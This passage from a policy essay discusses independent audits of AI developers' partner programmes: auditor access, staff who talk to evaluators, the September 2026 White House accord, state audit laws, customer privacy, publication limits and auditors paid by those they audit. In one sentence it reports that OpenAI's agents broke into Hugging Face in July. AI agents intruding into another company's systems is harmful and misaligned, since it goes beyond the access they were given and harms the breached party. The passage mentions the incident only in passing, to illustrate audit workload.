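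The four evaluators examine OpenAI's training and internal use, but thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That gap matters more for a staged release. At Anthropic, METR may publish on the company's incidents and practices, so it could look into how Anthropic approved its partners. But it has no access to customer data, which probably includes what partners sent to the model, and its access to Anthropic's systems doesn't extend to those of a company hosting the model.

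An auditor also needs employees who will talk, since they may know about a test the company left out. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that, but the dismissals could make other staff more cautious.

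Even with generous access, outsiders may get more material than they can review themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside investigators got six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Partners' logs could be just as hard to review. This is another reason to start with counts and matching entries, which ordinary software can check reliably.

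### The White House accord and state laws

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its work with four evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord and describes it as independent assessment of "our safety controls". A developer could satisfy that wording without letting anyone examine a partner or host. It could also choose to have them examined, because partners' controls, as well as the developer's own, affect whether outsiders can misuse a model.

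State law may eventually make audits less dependent on goodwill. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, too late for the releases of 2026. Even when a developer must be audited, the auditor could inspect its hosts only if the law or the developer's contract with them allowed it. California's auditor registry could help people find out who offers audits, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor or hosts to open their logs.

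### Customers' privacy

An auditor can check most of the five claims without reading what a partner sends to the model. A bank, for example, has good reason to object to an auditor reading its code. Times, request numbers, account names and key releases are enough to find a stolen API key or an extra server. The partner can also replace its employees' names with codes and keep the list that matches codes to names.

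These records can't show what people used the model for. A penetration tester who attacks a company without permission may produce the same counts as one who has permission. To check purpose, an auditor has to read a sample of requests, perhaps on the partner's premises and taking away only a conclusion. Partners that handle medical or legal files may refuse even that, but the auditor can still publish how many refused.

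### Secrecy about security

Developers worry that a published audit would help thieves and competitors. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, though talks with Anthropic had apparently progressed within days. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Judging a risk can require information that a developer regards as a trade secret, so developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree in good faith about what to publish.

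An auditor can keep details private and still say how much they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For a partner programme, the auditor could publish a verdict on each claim, the number of partners it inspected, and what it couldn't check. For example, it could report that it matched the logs of 188 out of 200 partners and that the other 12 refused. Customers and regulators could then ask about the refusals, while an attacker would learn almost nothing.

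### Auditors paid by the company they audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to judge it leniently. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, directly for its work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's ties to Anthropic are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's condition that evaluators be financially independent of it.

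METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting no payment for its evaluations. However, it uses access and tokens that companies provide, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A company chooses its evaluators and could withhold access and tokens from a critic. Unpaid evaluation is also not a complete solution, since a small nonprofit can't inspect 200 partners on donations.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But those examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't replace them. AI companies could come closer to that by paying into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire auditors and assign them for fixed terms. A developer then couldn't pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

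The fund wouldn't get an auditor into a partner's offices, but a developer can by making inspection a condition of joining the programme, when the partner still wants something from the developer. Cloud hosts will be harder to persuade to accept inspection, because a developer that depends on their chips has less bargaining power.
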